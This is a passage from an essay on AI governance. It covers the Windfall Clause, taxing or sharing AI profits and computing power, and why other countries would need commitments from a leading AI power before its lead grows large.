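The Windfall Clause proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. Suppose a company agrees to donate a tenth of its annual profits above 1 percent of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. The company would owe nothing until its annual profit exceeded $1.2 trillion. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $80 billion, or about $10 for each person in the world.

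Such a promise is easy to make while the profits are hypothetical, and a company may try to escape it once they are real. Dennis and colleagues think a legally binding promise would be more likely to be kept. OpenAI once capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a nonprofit, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Governments could instead tax AI profits and give more aid, or set up an international fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends around the world. The record of foreign aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. A donor could also threaten to stop giving unless other countries did what it wanted, as with aid from oil states.

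Sharing money doesn't make the hegemon need other countries again, and a recipient that depends on the payments has little power to punish the donor. The Windfall Clause could bind a company in advance, but only if a court were willing and able to enforce it against the hegemon's wishes. Sharing computing power could do more, because a country with chips on its own soil can keep using them after a quarrel with the hegemon, but that may also make computing power what the hegemon is least willing to share.

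### What has to come first

A hegemon can give aid or medicine at any time, however far ahead it is. But it has to accept limits on its power while other countries can still offer or threaten something. Pimpale points out that a leader has no reason to sign a treaty that would benefit only the countries behind it.

Foreign data centers, secure nuclear weapons and any allied frontier model would therefore have to be in place before the lead became large. A joint AGI project would too, since a country that already had AGI would have little reason to give its partners votes. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost of an allied model. He also worries that American companies are keeping their research more secret, which would make it harder to learn their methods by hiring their staff.

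Shares are less urgent, although they may become much more expensive. A Windfall Clause has to come before the windfall.

Davidson's second stage has the hardest timing problem. Nobody can build a superintelligence that refuses to crush other nations until superintelligence is possible, and by then those nations may have little leverage. They would have to get an early promise from the United States to build it that way, and watch whether the United States kept that promise as AI took over more of its military. Davidson wants them to start now by demanding to see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government and by pressing for military AI that obeys international law. The United States has more reason to agree while it still needs foreign chips and can't be sure it will beat China.
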